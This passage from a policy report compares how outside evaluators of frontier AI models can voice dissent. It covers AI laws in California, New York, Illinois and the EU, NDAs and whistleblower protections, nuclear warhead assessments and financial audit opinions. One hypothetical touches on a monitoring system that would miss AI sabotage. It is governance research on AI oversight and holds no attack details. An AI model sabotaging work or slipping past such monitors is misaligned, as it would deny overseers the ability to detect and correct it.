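SB 53 gives a private dissent some legal weight. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If an evaluator warns a developer in writing that its monitoring system would miss most sabotage, and the developer then publishes a claim that the system is reliable, the warning would make it harder to defend that claim as reasonable. However, only California's attorney general can sue, for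 at most $1 million per violation, and the attorney general may never learn of the warning.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

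### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

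The audit checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act and does not independently test how dangerous a model is. But that section requires a developer to follow its own safety framework and bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could hardly ignore evidence that a published risk claim was wrong. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

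The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements in a signed report. The auditor must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied", which comes close to requiring the auditor to put any dissent on record.

However, the developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, within 30 days and with "appropriate redactions", together with a summary of the findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that the developer must also give state officials "the audit report", but the statute specifies a redacted copy, and gives officials access on request to the report "with redactions". A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, although the act does not say how.

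The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. If the developer redacted too much of the report, the auditor might be unable to say so. The act gives the auditor no express right to comment on redactions, like the one METR has at Anthropic. The developer must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, so a court could eventually see what was removed.

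Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer therefore has good reason to bargain over the report's wording and to choose a more lenient auditor the next year. The act requires it to hire an auditor every year but not to keep the same one.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". It expressly does not require anyone to hire one. These organisations must report to the state each year on their methods and any changes to their funding, but they do not have to report their findings. Under this law, unlike the others, the organisations redact their own reports.

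The agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions", including through contractual safeguards. The law does not mention publication, but the agency could reasonably decide that an auditor is not independent if its client can block its report. Such a decision would discourage approval rights over reports without banning them.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September. An earlier version, as summarized by LegiList, barred auditors from disclosing confidential information "except under certain circumstances" and from preventing or punishing certain whistleblowing by employees. If these provisions survived into the final law, AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff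 from their own employer but gives the auditor a legal duty of secrecy in addition to its contractual one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks to health, safety or society), and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act lets them do the testing themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so, who would not need the developer's invitation.

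The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, but developers choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. They send the AI Office a report on each model, but include the evaluators' reports only where confidentiality obligations allow, so an NDA can still keep a finding from the regulator.

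The code gives more protection to evaluators who study models already on the market. Signatories promise not to take legal action against these evaluators over their testing or publications if they follow certain rules. A signatory may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would increase the risk. This limit is firmer than any reported in the agreements with embedded evaluators, but it does not cover tests before release.

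The table compares the laws. "Listed reasons" are the grounds for redaction in SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer use an outside evaluator? | Where do the findings go? | May the developer redact? | Does it protect outside evaluators from retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | No; the voluntary code asks for it, with exceptions | AI Office; under the code, a public summary where needed | Yes, in public summaries under the code | Probably, through the EU's whistleblower directive |
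| California SB 53 | In force | No, but it must disclose how far it did | Published summary of risk assessments | Yes, for listed reasons | Not expressly |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; rules due by 2028 | No | State receives methods, not findings | The auditor redacts | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No; it registers auditors | Earlier version limited auditors' disclosures | Not addressed in published summaries | Earlier version covered auditors' own staff |
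| New York RAISE Act | Effective January 2027 | No, but it must disclose how far it did | Published summary of risk assessments | Yes, for listed reasons | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Effective January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit | Developer publishes the report and sends it to the state | Yes, for listed reasons | Not expressly |

### Agreements and proposals without legal force

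Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it cannot release an auditor from an NDA or penalise a company for replacing a critical auditor. A company that broke its promises would face embarrassment at most.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal and gives evaluators no rights. A federal law could nonetheless affect state laws. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if that law required equivalent outside audits. California and New York set no such condition for accepting federal incident-reporting rules.

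The agreements between developers and the British and American government institutes are also voluntary, and OpenAI describes its own agreements with both that way. OpenAI says that CAISI reported security flaws to the company immediately, but does not say whether CAISI could have told the public if the company had refused to fix them. A legal right of access would not be enough to reproduce this kind of work. For the British institute's tests, OpenAI shared internal policy guidance and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, and a hostile developer could obey an access law without giving any such help.

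### Whistleblower law and the 2024 dispute at OpenAI

Some laws limit what a confidentiality agreement can forbid. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects any individual, not only employees. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities arm paid $18 million to settle a case under the rule about agreements with its clients.

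The rule also covers private companies, but only for securities violations. A dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation, though misleading investors about it could be. If a developer assured investors that its controls were sound after an evaluator had told it otherwise, the evaluator's staff could report that to the SEC even if their NDA prohibited it.

The rule came up in a dispute over OpenAI's agreements with its employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents. The following month 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published an open letter. The signatories asked companies not to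 retaliate against critics, to set up anonymous channels to regulators and the public, and to give up agreements that stop staff from speaking out, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They said OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

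The supplier clauses that OpenAI published the next year also require written approval before an evaluator discloses anything. The contracts may also contain an exception for whistleblowers that OpenAI did not publish. Without one, OpenAI could not lawfully enforce the clauses against someone who went to the SEC.

SB 53 addressed part of the open letter. It bans contracts that stop a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to show that the developer broke a law, so this protection is more useful than the SEC's to someone who has found a dangerous model. The protection does not cover telling the press. Illinois has copied the provision.

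### Is an outside evaluator an employee?

Both states define a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, without specifying the employer. Read literally, the definition includes a METR researcher who assesses a developer's models. If the definition did apply, the developer could not use its contract to stop that researcher from warning the attorney general.

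Other provisions of SB 53 suggest that "covered employees" does not include outside evaluators. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year, and large developers must also run an internal complaints process. These duties make most sense for a developer's own staff. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees. SB 53 does not, so a court could easily conclude that the legislature left them out on purpose. The question is hardest for embedded evaluators, who have desks and computers at the developer but are employed by someone else.

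Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which now bars employers from punishing an employee for disclosing, in good faith, "any violation" of the AI law. Other parts of the act concern the employer's own conduct, but this provision has no such limit, so it seems to bar an evaluator in Illinois from dismissing a researcher for reporting a developer's violation. It would not stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access.

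Federal law is similarly uneven. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention breach-of-contract claims. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors. The contractor in that case was accused of punishing its own employees, which is a different problem from a client dropping a contractor that criticized it. METR, which takes no payment from developers, might not count as a contractor.

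An evaluating organisation has even less protection than its staff. Under the SEC's rules a whistleblower must be an individual, so a METR employee could qualify but METR could not. The SEC's law against retaliation covers only employment, so it does not apply when an evaluator loses access to a model.

European law comes closest to covering the whole relationship. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, volunteers, and organisations connected with them through work. It lists cancelling a contract for services early as an example of retaliation. A person who reports properly and has reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary does not breach a duty of confidentiality. Since August 2026 these protections have covered reports of AI Act infringements.

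The directive protects an evaluator only if the report concerns a breach of EU law, and a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken the AI Act. It is also unclear how far the directive would help an American evaluator working for an American developer in San Francisco, where much of this testing takes place. A developer that replaced an evaluator when the contract expired could say that it simply preferred another one, which would be hard to disprove.

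## How nuclear weapons laboratories report dissent in secret

American law requires the people in charge of assessing nuclear warheads to report every year, and their reports go to the President and Congress. The officials who pass the reports on may not change them. The reports are secret, so a serious disagreement about a warhead can reach the President without the public learning of it. Outside evaluators of AI are not required by American law to tell the government what they find.

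The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Since then its three weapons laboratories have assessed ageing warheads using computer simulations, records of old tests and inspections of weapons taken from the stockpile. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees all three. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the warheads in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002.

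### How the laboratories check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals in the Cold War and still use different computer codes and models of how plutonium behaves. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), when the two labs get similar results by different methods, both tend to trust the results. When the results differ, the labs look for the reason.

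In 2008 the two directors and the NNSA set up a regular exchange. A director names the issues he wants examined in one of his laboratory's warheads. A team at the other laboratory simulates the weapon with its own tools and reports straight to him, and he weighs its findings against his own designers' reply. Current and former directors told the committee that the exchange works because neither laboratory wins or loses. The results are for the director alone, and no funding depends on them.

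A competition to design a new warhead went much worse. Each laboratory criticised the other's design in a large meeting in front of officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department, and the committee found that the resentment had lasted for years. This is some evidence that people discuss faults more constructively in private.

The law also requires every director to appoint at least one red team, which here means a group of experts who challenge the laboratory's own assessment. Each team must include some from both of the other laboratories. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked at how this worked in 2005 and 2006. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) reports that red team members could interview laboratory staff without telling management first, which is more freedom than Apollo has at OpenAI. Some members were retired employees, whom officials considered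 more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they depended on data from the people they were challenging.

A red team gives its findings to the head of the laboratory it has criticised. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw them, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with staff.

### From a director's desk to Congress

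In 2025 Congress moved the reporting duty from 50 U.S.C. 2525 to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. The three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons, must each report by 1 December every year. Each report goes to the Secretary of Energy or of Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments.

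The report must state whether any underground test explosion is necessary and, if so, which one and why no alternative would work. A laboratory director must also summarise and discuss the red team's findings. Each official must disclose anything that made it harder to judge the weapons accurately. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cover the shortening of SecureBio's test of Astra.

By 1 February the two Secretaries must send the President "each report, without change", with any comments and their own conclusions. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March and may add comments. If he does not forward it, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees on their reports themselves by 30 March. The section sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and it requires all these documents to be submitted in classified form only.

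The Nuclear Weapons Council writes a summary to accompany the original reports. Three levels of officials have to agree on its text, which took more than five months when GAO examined the process. They could soften a disagreement, but readers in Congress can compare the summary with the reports. The summary for the 2005 round did include disagreements. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed on whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors differed with Strategic Command on the long-term need for test explosions. GAO published both disagreements, so the public learned their subjects but not the details.

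The whole cycle took about 14 months, too slow for an emergency. Officials told GAO that if a fault required a test explosion, they would notify the Secretaries, the President and Congress at once, outside the yearly process.

How far a dissent must travel depends on who holds it.

| Who disagrees | Who must receive the dissent | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director or head of Strategic Command | Secretary, Nuclear Weapons Council, President, Congress | The official's own report, unchanged |
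| Red team | Director of the laboratory under review | Its full findings |
| Red team | Secretary, Nuclear Weapons Council, President, Congress | The director's "concise summary" and discussion |
| Individual scientist | Nobody, under this law | Whatever a red team or director chooses to take up |

The ban on changes protects only the directors' words, so a director could play down a red team's criticism by summarising it mildly. The law gives the red team no right to see the summary before it goes out.

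### The dispute over the W76 warhead

The W76 was the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal in the early 2000s, and its critics raised one of the few technical disputes of this kind that outsiders can follow. Los Alamos designed the warhead for submarine missiles, where weight matters, so it gave the W76 a very thin metal case. The case has to hold together for microseconds while a small atomic explosion ignites the main fuel. If it breaks up too early, the weapon explodes with far less force than intended.

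In 1996 and 1997, separate teams from Los Alamos and Livermore examined the W76 warhead for its coming overhaul, in the first intensive review of a warhead since test explosions ended. Richard Morse, a physicist who had left Los Alamos twenty years earlier, came back to help. He specialised in turbulence in very hot gases, and he argued that tiny irregularities in the case would probably make the weapon fail. In *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War*, published in The New York Times, Broad (2005) reported that Morse said he was soon "disinvited" from the evaluation. Everet Beckner, the NNSA official in charge of the arsenal, said the joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon."

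A dispute like this can persist even when both sides expect the weapon to work. The laboratories judge a warhead by comparing the margin, meaning how far each critical factor is from the point of failure, with the uncertainty in that figure. In an invented example, a part fails if some quantity drops below 50, and both sides expect 60, so the margin is 10. If the laboratory puts the uncertainty at 4, the part looks safe, but a critic who puts it at 12 thinks the part might fail. Without a test explosion, they have to settle the matter by arguing about calculations.

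Morse tried again in 2003 because the Navy's submarines were becoming more important to the nuclear force. In March 2004 he led a group of critics in a secret meeting at Los Alamos with laboratory and federal officials, including Beckner. Morse called it "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials had not been candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses had left him with "high confidence that this nuclear weapon is a good design". Both men had a stake in the dispute, since it concerned Morse's specialty and Beckner's arsenal, and the calculations that could show who was right are secret.

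So the official responsible for the stockpile heard the dissent in person. Outsiders can't tell whether it went further. It may have appeared in a red team's findings or in a director's report to the President, but those are classified, and GAO did not mention the W76 in the disagreements it described publicly. Either way, the two Secretaries kept certifying the stockpile as a whole. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that they had done so for 11 years without test explosions.

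The public found out through the press. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, credits John Fleck of the Albuquerque Journal with reporting on the secret meeting, and mentions two published letters, one defending the warhead and one by Morse attacking it. The reports began in early July 2004, and days later the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on how such warhead cases behave in the first microseconds of an explosion. The timing suggests that publicity helped prompt the symposium, although the laboratory may already have been planning it. In public, officials denied that there was a problem and pointed to the weapon's record in past tests.

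Beckner did say that the W76 was a candidate for redesign under a new programme to replace old warheads with more reliable ones. Congress removed that programme's funding two years in a row, and Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, called it "effectively dead". The W76 overhaul went ahead and, according to the National Academies committee, largely rebuilt the original nuclear design with some changes of materials. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W76 Warhead*, a reference page last updated in 2007, reported no known work on Morse's objection. This is weak evidence that none had begun, because such work would probably be secret too.

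The yearly reporting law, which Congress passed between Morse's two attempts, guaranteed a hearing to laboratory directors but not to him. He did present his case to the responsible official, and he could tell a newspaper that the warheads were "at best unreliable and probably much worse" without revealing the classified details. An evaluator under an NDA like METR's with OpenAI might need the developer's permission to publish a similar conclusion.

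### How well the comparison fits

The main structural difference from AI evaluation is that a laboratory director's doubts about a warhead must reach the President and Congress, even if the public never learns of them. An AI evaluator bound by an NDA may be unable to tell either the government or the public, and can count on reaching only the developer's staff and sometimes its board.

The roles do not match exactly, though. A laboratory director runs the organisation that designed the warhead, so he is more like a developer's chief executive than like METR. The red team is closer to METR, since it comes partly from outside and gives its criticism to the organisation it criticises. The nuclear law then requires the director to pass on at least a summary of that criticism. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to send evaluators' findings to a named official, along with any reply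 the developers wanted to add. In the earlier invented case, an official would have learned about the checkpoint's fault before the launch, and the developer's trade secrets would have remained unpublished.

Some features of the nuclear system would be hard to copy. The government pays for the laboratories and owns the weapons, so nobody disputes its right to hear about faults in them, whereas an AI model belongs to a private company. The financial incentives also differ. A laboratory that finds a flaw may win work designing a replacement, while an AI evaluator that finds one does not usually get to build the next model. Lewis thought Morse's criticism was a perfect excuse for people who wanted new warheads or new tests. The NNSA tells laboratory staff not to use their technical assessments to promote particular upgrades or facilities.

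At the nuclear weapons laboratories, reviewers, directors and the officials who read their reports all hold security clearances and work under one system for handling secrets. AI has no such system, so a developer could reasonably worry about where a report would go after it reached a government office.

The third is that Los Alamos and Livermore have both designed nuclear weapons, and each can redo the other's calculations from scratch. METR does not train frontier models. The nearest equivalent would be Anthropic examining OpenAI's unreleased models with full access to its data, which OpenAI would be very unlikely to accept. A weapons laboratory also can't exclude the other two from its reviews, because the law requires every red team to include experts from both. A director can still choose which experts, though, and Morse's account suggests that guaranteeing an institution a place on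 the team does not protect an individual critic.

### Was the review too insular?

The National Academies committee judged the laboratories' reviews generally "healthy and robust" and found no clear case in which review had missed a problem, but it worried that the laboratories relied too much on insiders. Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year related to nuclear weapons, and about half were entirely internal. The committee warned that insiders may be too close to a weapon to notice subtle weaknesses and may fall into groupthink.

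Sandia's staff missed a mathematical error in a safety signal despite in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed for years about how plutonium ages, and a nuclear fuel specialist with no weapons experience suggested a method that both then adopted. Some observers also feared that the two laboratories were becoming too alike as staff moved between them and they shared more codes.

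Even the outside checks rely on people with similar careers. Strategic Command's yearly review draws on retired weapons designers and retired members of the nuclear forces. The committee called that review very valuable, based on the opinion of its own members who had been associated with it. The review has not found a missed problem, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because without test explosions a mistake that all the insiders share could go unnoticed for decades.

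Secrecy makes this worse, since only people with clearances can examine a weapon such as the W76 warhead. AI evaluators are also a small group, but anyone can test a model once it is on sale, as Epoch AI did with o3.

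## How auditors paid by their clients state disagreement

An auditor of company accounts is in much the same position as an AI evaluator. The company hires and pays the auditor and opens its records to it, and the auditor must keep what it learns confidential. But the audit has to end in an opinion the public can read, and auditors have standard forms for stating that the accounts are wrong. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Most other countries use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

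### Hired by the client, with limits

At a US listed company, a committee of the board appoints the auditor and sets its fee, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts. The committee can replace the auditor, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires audited accounts, so a company that drops a critical auditor has to find another firm willing to sign the audit report. An AI developer can usually carry on without an evaluator after dropping one.

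The SEC also restricts financial and business ties between auditors and their clients. According to its *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, or has the auditor check its own work, act as a manager or promote the client. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably break these rules if Accenture were auditing Anthropic's accounts.

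Ethics rules forbid auditors to reveal a client's information without the client's consent, except where auditing standards require it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), if a company leaves out of its accounts something that the accounting rules require, the auditor should normally include the missing information in its own report. METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions does not include a right to publish the redacted information.

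### The forms of opinion

The SEC's rule on audit reports, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires the auditor to state its opinion clearly. The auditor can choose among four kinds of opinion, and can add a warning that the company may not survive. In most cases, the choice of opinion depends on whether an error is material and whether it is pervasive. An error is material if it is large or important enough to influence a reasonable reader of the accounts. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, an error is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

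| Form | US test (PCAOB) | International test (IAASB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion ("unmodified" in international standards) | The accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects | The auditor has enough evidence that the accounts as a whole contain no material error |
| Qualified opinion | The accounts are fair except for a material error or a gap in the evidence | The actual or possible error is material but not pervasive |
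| Adverse opinion | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The auditor has enough evidence of error that is material and pervasive |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor could not do enough work to form an opinion | The missing evidence could hide error that is material and pervasive |
| Going-concern warning | There is substantial doubt that the company can continue, for up to a year after the date of the accounts | A material uncertainty may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to continue |

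The rules on wording are nearly as strict as the tests. A qualified opinion must use "except" or "exception". The PCAOB forbids "subject to" because it considers the phrase neither clear nor forceful enough. A US going-concern warning must include the words "substantial doubt", and the PCAOB's *AS 2415* rules out conditional wording, such as saying that doubt will arise if losses continue. An auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the work it did, because the list could distract readers from the disclaimer. An auditor also cannot soften an adverse opinion by praising individual parts of the accounts.

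### One company, five reports

Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $10 million. Auditors often start by treating an error above 5% of pre-tax profit, or $500,000 in this case, as material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows this as a first step but not the whole test, because a smaller error can still matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

If the auditor finds only a trivial error of $50,000, it gives an unqualified opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows this when the auditor has followed the board's standards and concludes that the accounts as a whole are presented fairly, even if some figures are not exact.

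Suppose Northgate values some old pumps at the $20 million they cost to make, although it can sell them for only $17 million. Accounting rules require the lower figure, so inventory and pre-tax profit are both $3 million too high. The error is clearly material, since true pre-tax profit is $7 million. But it affects one group of products and a few figures that follow from them, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion. The auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for" the inventory, and gives the size of the error. With tax at 25%, net profit should be $5.25 million instead of $7.5 million.

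In another version of the year, Northgate starts recording sales when customers place orders instead of when it ships the pumps. Its sales include $40 million for pumps that are still in its warehouse and cost $28 million to make. Sales should be $110 million, and the $10 million profit should be a $2 million loss. The amounts customers owe, the inventory and the tax are also wrong. Listing exceptions would not make the accounts usable, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

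The auditor may also be unable to check the figures. Suppose Northgate says it has $60 million of pumps in a warehouse abroad but will not let the auditor count them. Under the international standard, the auditor must ask the managers to lift the restriction, then tell the board and look for other evidence, such as confirmation from the warehouse's owner. If this fails, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion, because the possible error covers 30% of the company's assets. The PCAOB says an auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client has significantly restricted the work.

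If the warehouse held only $3 million of pumps, a qualified opinion might be enough. The auditor would then have to make the exception for the possible errors in the accounts, not for the missed inspection. The PCAOB considers "except for the limitation on our work" unacceptable wording. Readers would learn about the auditor's difficulty but not which figures may be wrong.

In the last version, the accounts are accurate but Northgate is running out of money. It has $6 million in cash and expects to bring in another $8 million before a $25 million loan falls due in September 2028, so it will be $11 million short. Its managers plan to sell a factory for $15 million. If a buyer has signed a contract and can pay, the auditor may conclude that the plan removes the doubt about whether Northgate can stay in business. If the managers only hope to find a buyer, the auditor adds a going-concern warning.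 The opinion stays unqualified as long as the accounts describe the problem properly. If they don't, the auditor has to give a qualified or adverse opinion as well.

The date a loan is due can also matter. If the accounts are for the year to 31 December 2027 and the directors approve them on 15 March 2028, the US auditor's own assessment runs no later than 31 December 2028. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), the auditor must ask the managers to look ahead at least to 15 March 2029. A loan due in February 2029 would fall within the international period but outside the US one. American accounting rules narrow this gap by making managers assess the year after the company issues its accounts, and auditors check that assessment, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going concern management and auditor responsibilities*.

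The IAASB revised the international standard after company failures raised questions about what auditors had done (IAASB, 2025). The revised standard applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An auditor that finds no material uncertainty about a company's survival will normally have to say so in a separate section, and add that this does not guarantee the company will survive. A US auditor with no substantial doubt can leave the subject out, and the PCAOB warns readers not to treat the omission as assurance.

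### Settlement before publication

Readers of US listed companies' accounts very rarely see a qualified or adverse opinion, because the SEC generally does not accept accounts that carry one. In published guidance, the SEC's staff say that a qualified opinion does not meet the requirement for audited accounts. If the auditor could not do all the necessary work, the staff consider that the required audit has not taken place. If the accounts break accounting rules, the staff presume that the accounts are inaccurate or misleading, even if the auditor has explained the error.

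The SEC treats an annual report with such an opinion as late, which can stop the company from using a short form to sell new shares. It rarely grants waivers. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC was already objecting to companies offering shares to the public with audit opinions that contained very serious qualifications.

The main exception is going-concern warnings, which the SEC accepts if the company prominently describes its financial difficulties and a viable plan for dealing with them. This makes sense because a company can fix a wrong valuation of its pumps by editing its accounts, but not a real shortage of cash.

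Northgate's managers will therefore probably never publish the accounts with the $3 million error. The auditor tells the board what it intends to write and why, and the international standard requires it to share the exact wording. The board can supply more evidence but cannot edit the opinion. Because the SEC would reject the report, Northgate reduces the value of the pumps and publishes a profit of $7 million. The auditor gives an unqualified opinion, which does not show that the managers had wanted to report $10 million.

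The two sides can also compromise. Northgate might reduce the value by $2.8 million and argue that the remaining $200,000 is a matter of judgement. The auditor could still issue an unqualified opinion, since $200,000 is below the materiality threshold. An unqualified opinion therefore shows that the auditor accepted the final accounts, but not that it agreed with the managers' first version or with every figure in the final one.

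This arrangement benefits investors by giving them corrected figures instead of wrong figures with an explanation, but they cannot tell how hard the managers resisted or how often the auditor gave way. METR has sometimes been more open, as when it disclosed how many issues an earlier draft of its 2025 review had listed.

Some evidence of a settled dispute may still become public. Larger listed companies must publish their auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. The SEC does not reject an annual report just because that opinion is adverse. If Northgate's controls missed the $3 million error, the auditor might give an unqualified opinion on the corrected accounts and an adverse one on the controls. Auditors of many listed companies must also describe the most difficult judgements in the audit, which could include the value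 of the pumps, but they need not say that the managers disagreed with them.

The SEC's refusal gives more leverage to an auditor willing to withhold an unqualified opinion, but it also leaves no mild way to dissent publicly about the accounts. An auditor with a moderate objection has to either sign an unqualified opinion or seriously harm the client, and an auditor who fears losing the client may be tempted to decide that the error is not material.

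### When the auditor leaves

A US listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change in a public filing, normally within four business days. It must say whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, but need not give the reason. It must also disclose any going-concern warning from the last two years and any adverse opinion on its internal controls, according to Computerwoche's *SEC tries untangling some 8-K rules*.

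The company must also describe its disagreements with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years and the months since. The rule covers any dispute that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had not been settled, including those the company did settle to the auditor's satisfaction. If Northgate dismissed its auditor in June 2028, the argument over the pumps would become public, even though the auditor had given an unqualified opinion in March.

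The company gives the former auditor a copy of this account and asks for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, on which points. The letter also becomes public. The company must say whether it has allowed the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about the disagreements. A company that wants a more compliant auditor can still look for one, but investors and the new auditor will know there was a dispute. The rule is weaker if the former auditor accepts a bland account, perhaps to avoid a quarrel.

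A separate rule covers illegal acts. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act to investigate and, unless the act is clearly trivial, to make sure the board's audit committee knows about it. Suppose Northgate's finance chief has forged shipping documents, the effect on the accounts is material, and neither the managers nor the board acts in time. If the auditor expects to depart from its standard report or resign as a result, it must report its conclusions directly to the board.

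The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor reports on Monday and has no copy by the end of Tuesday, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it also resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says. As with the nuclear laboratories, the finding goes to the government even if the people it embarrasses want to withhold it. But the duty covers only illegal acts that affect the accounts, so Section 10A would not require an auditor who thought Northgate's pumps were dangerous to report that. Other countries have their own rules, and the IAASB requires auditors who plan a going-concern warning to check whether they must inform an outside authority.

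### What AI evaluation lacks

AI evaluators have no fixed wording for dissent. METR's ratings of Anthropic's claims come closest, but METR devised them itself and no other evaluator has to use them. Apollo's reservation about GPT-6 Astra was close to a disclaimer, but it appeared in the system card without a heading like the "Disclaimer of Opinion" an audit report would use.

Evaluators also rarely have to give an opinion, and may agree to a task that would not support one. The Illinois audits will require a verdict, but only on legal compliance. A required opinion on safety would need a standard like the detailed accounting rule that auditors can apply to Northgate's pumps, but nobody has agreed on how safe a model must be. Evaluators could instead give an opinion on a specific claim by the developer, as METR already does.

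No rule found in American or European AI laws requires a public notice when an evaluator leaves. A developer could announce the departure without revealing secrets. Describing past disagreements would be harder, because a dispute about a model's safety may depend on how the developer trained it. The evaluator's letter would therefore need to be redacted as carefully as its reports.

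## How often auditors warn, and what the warnings cost

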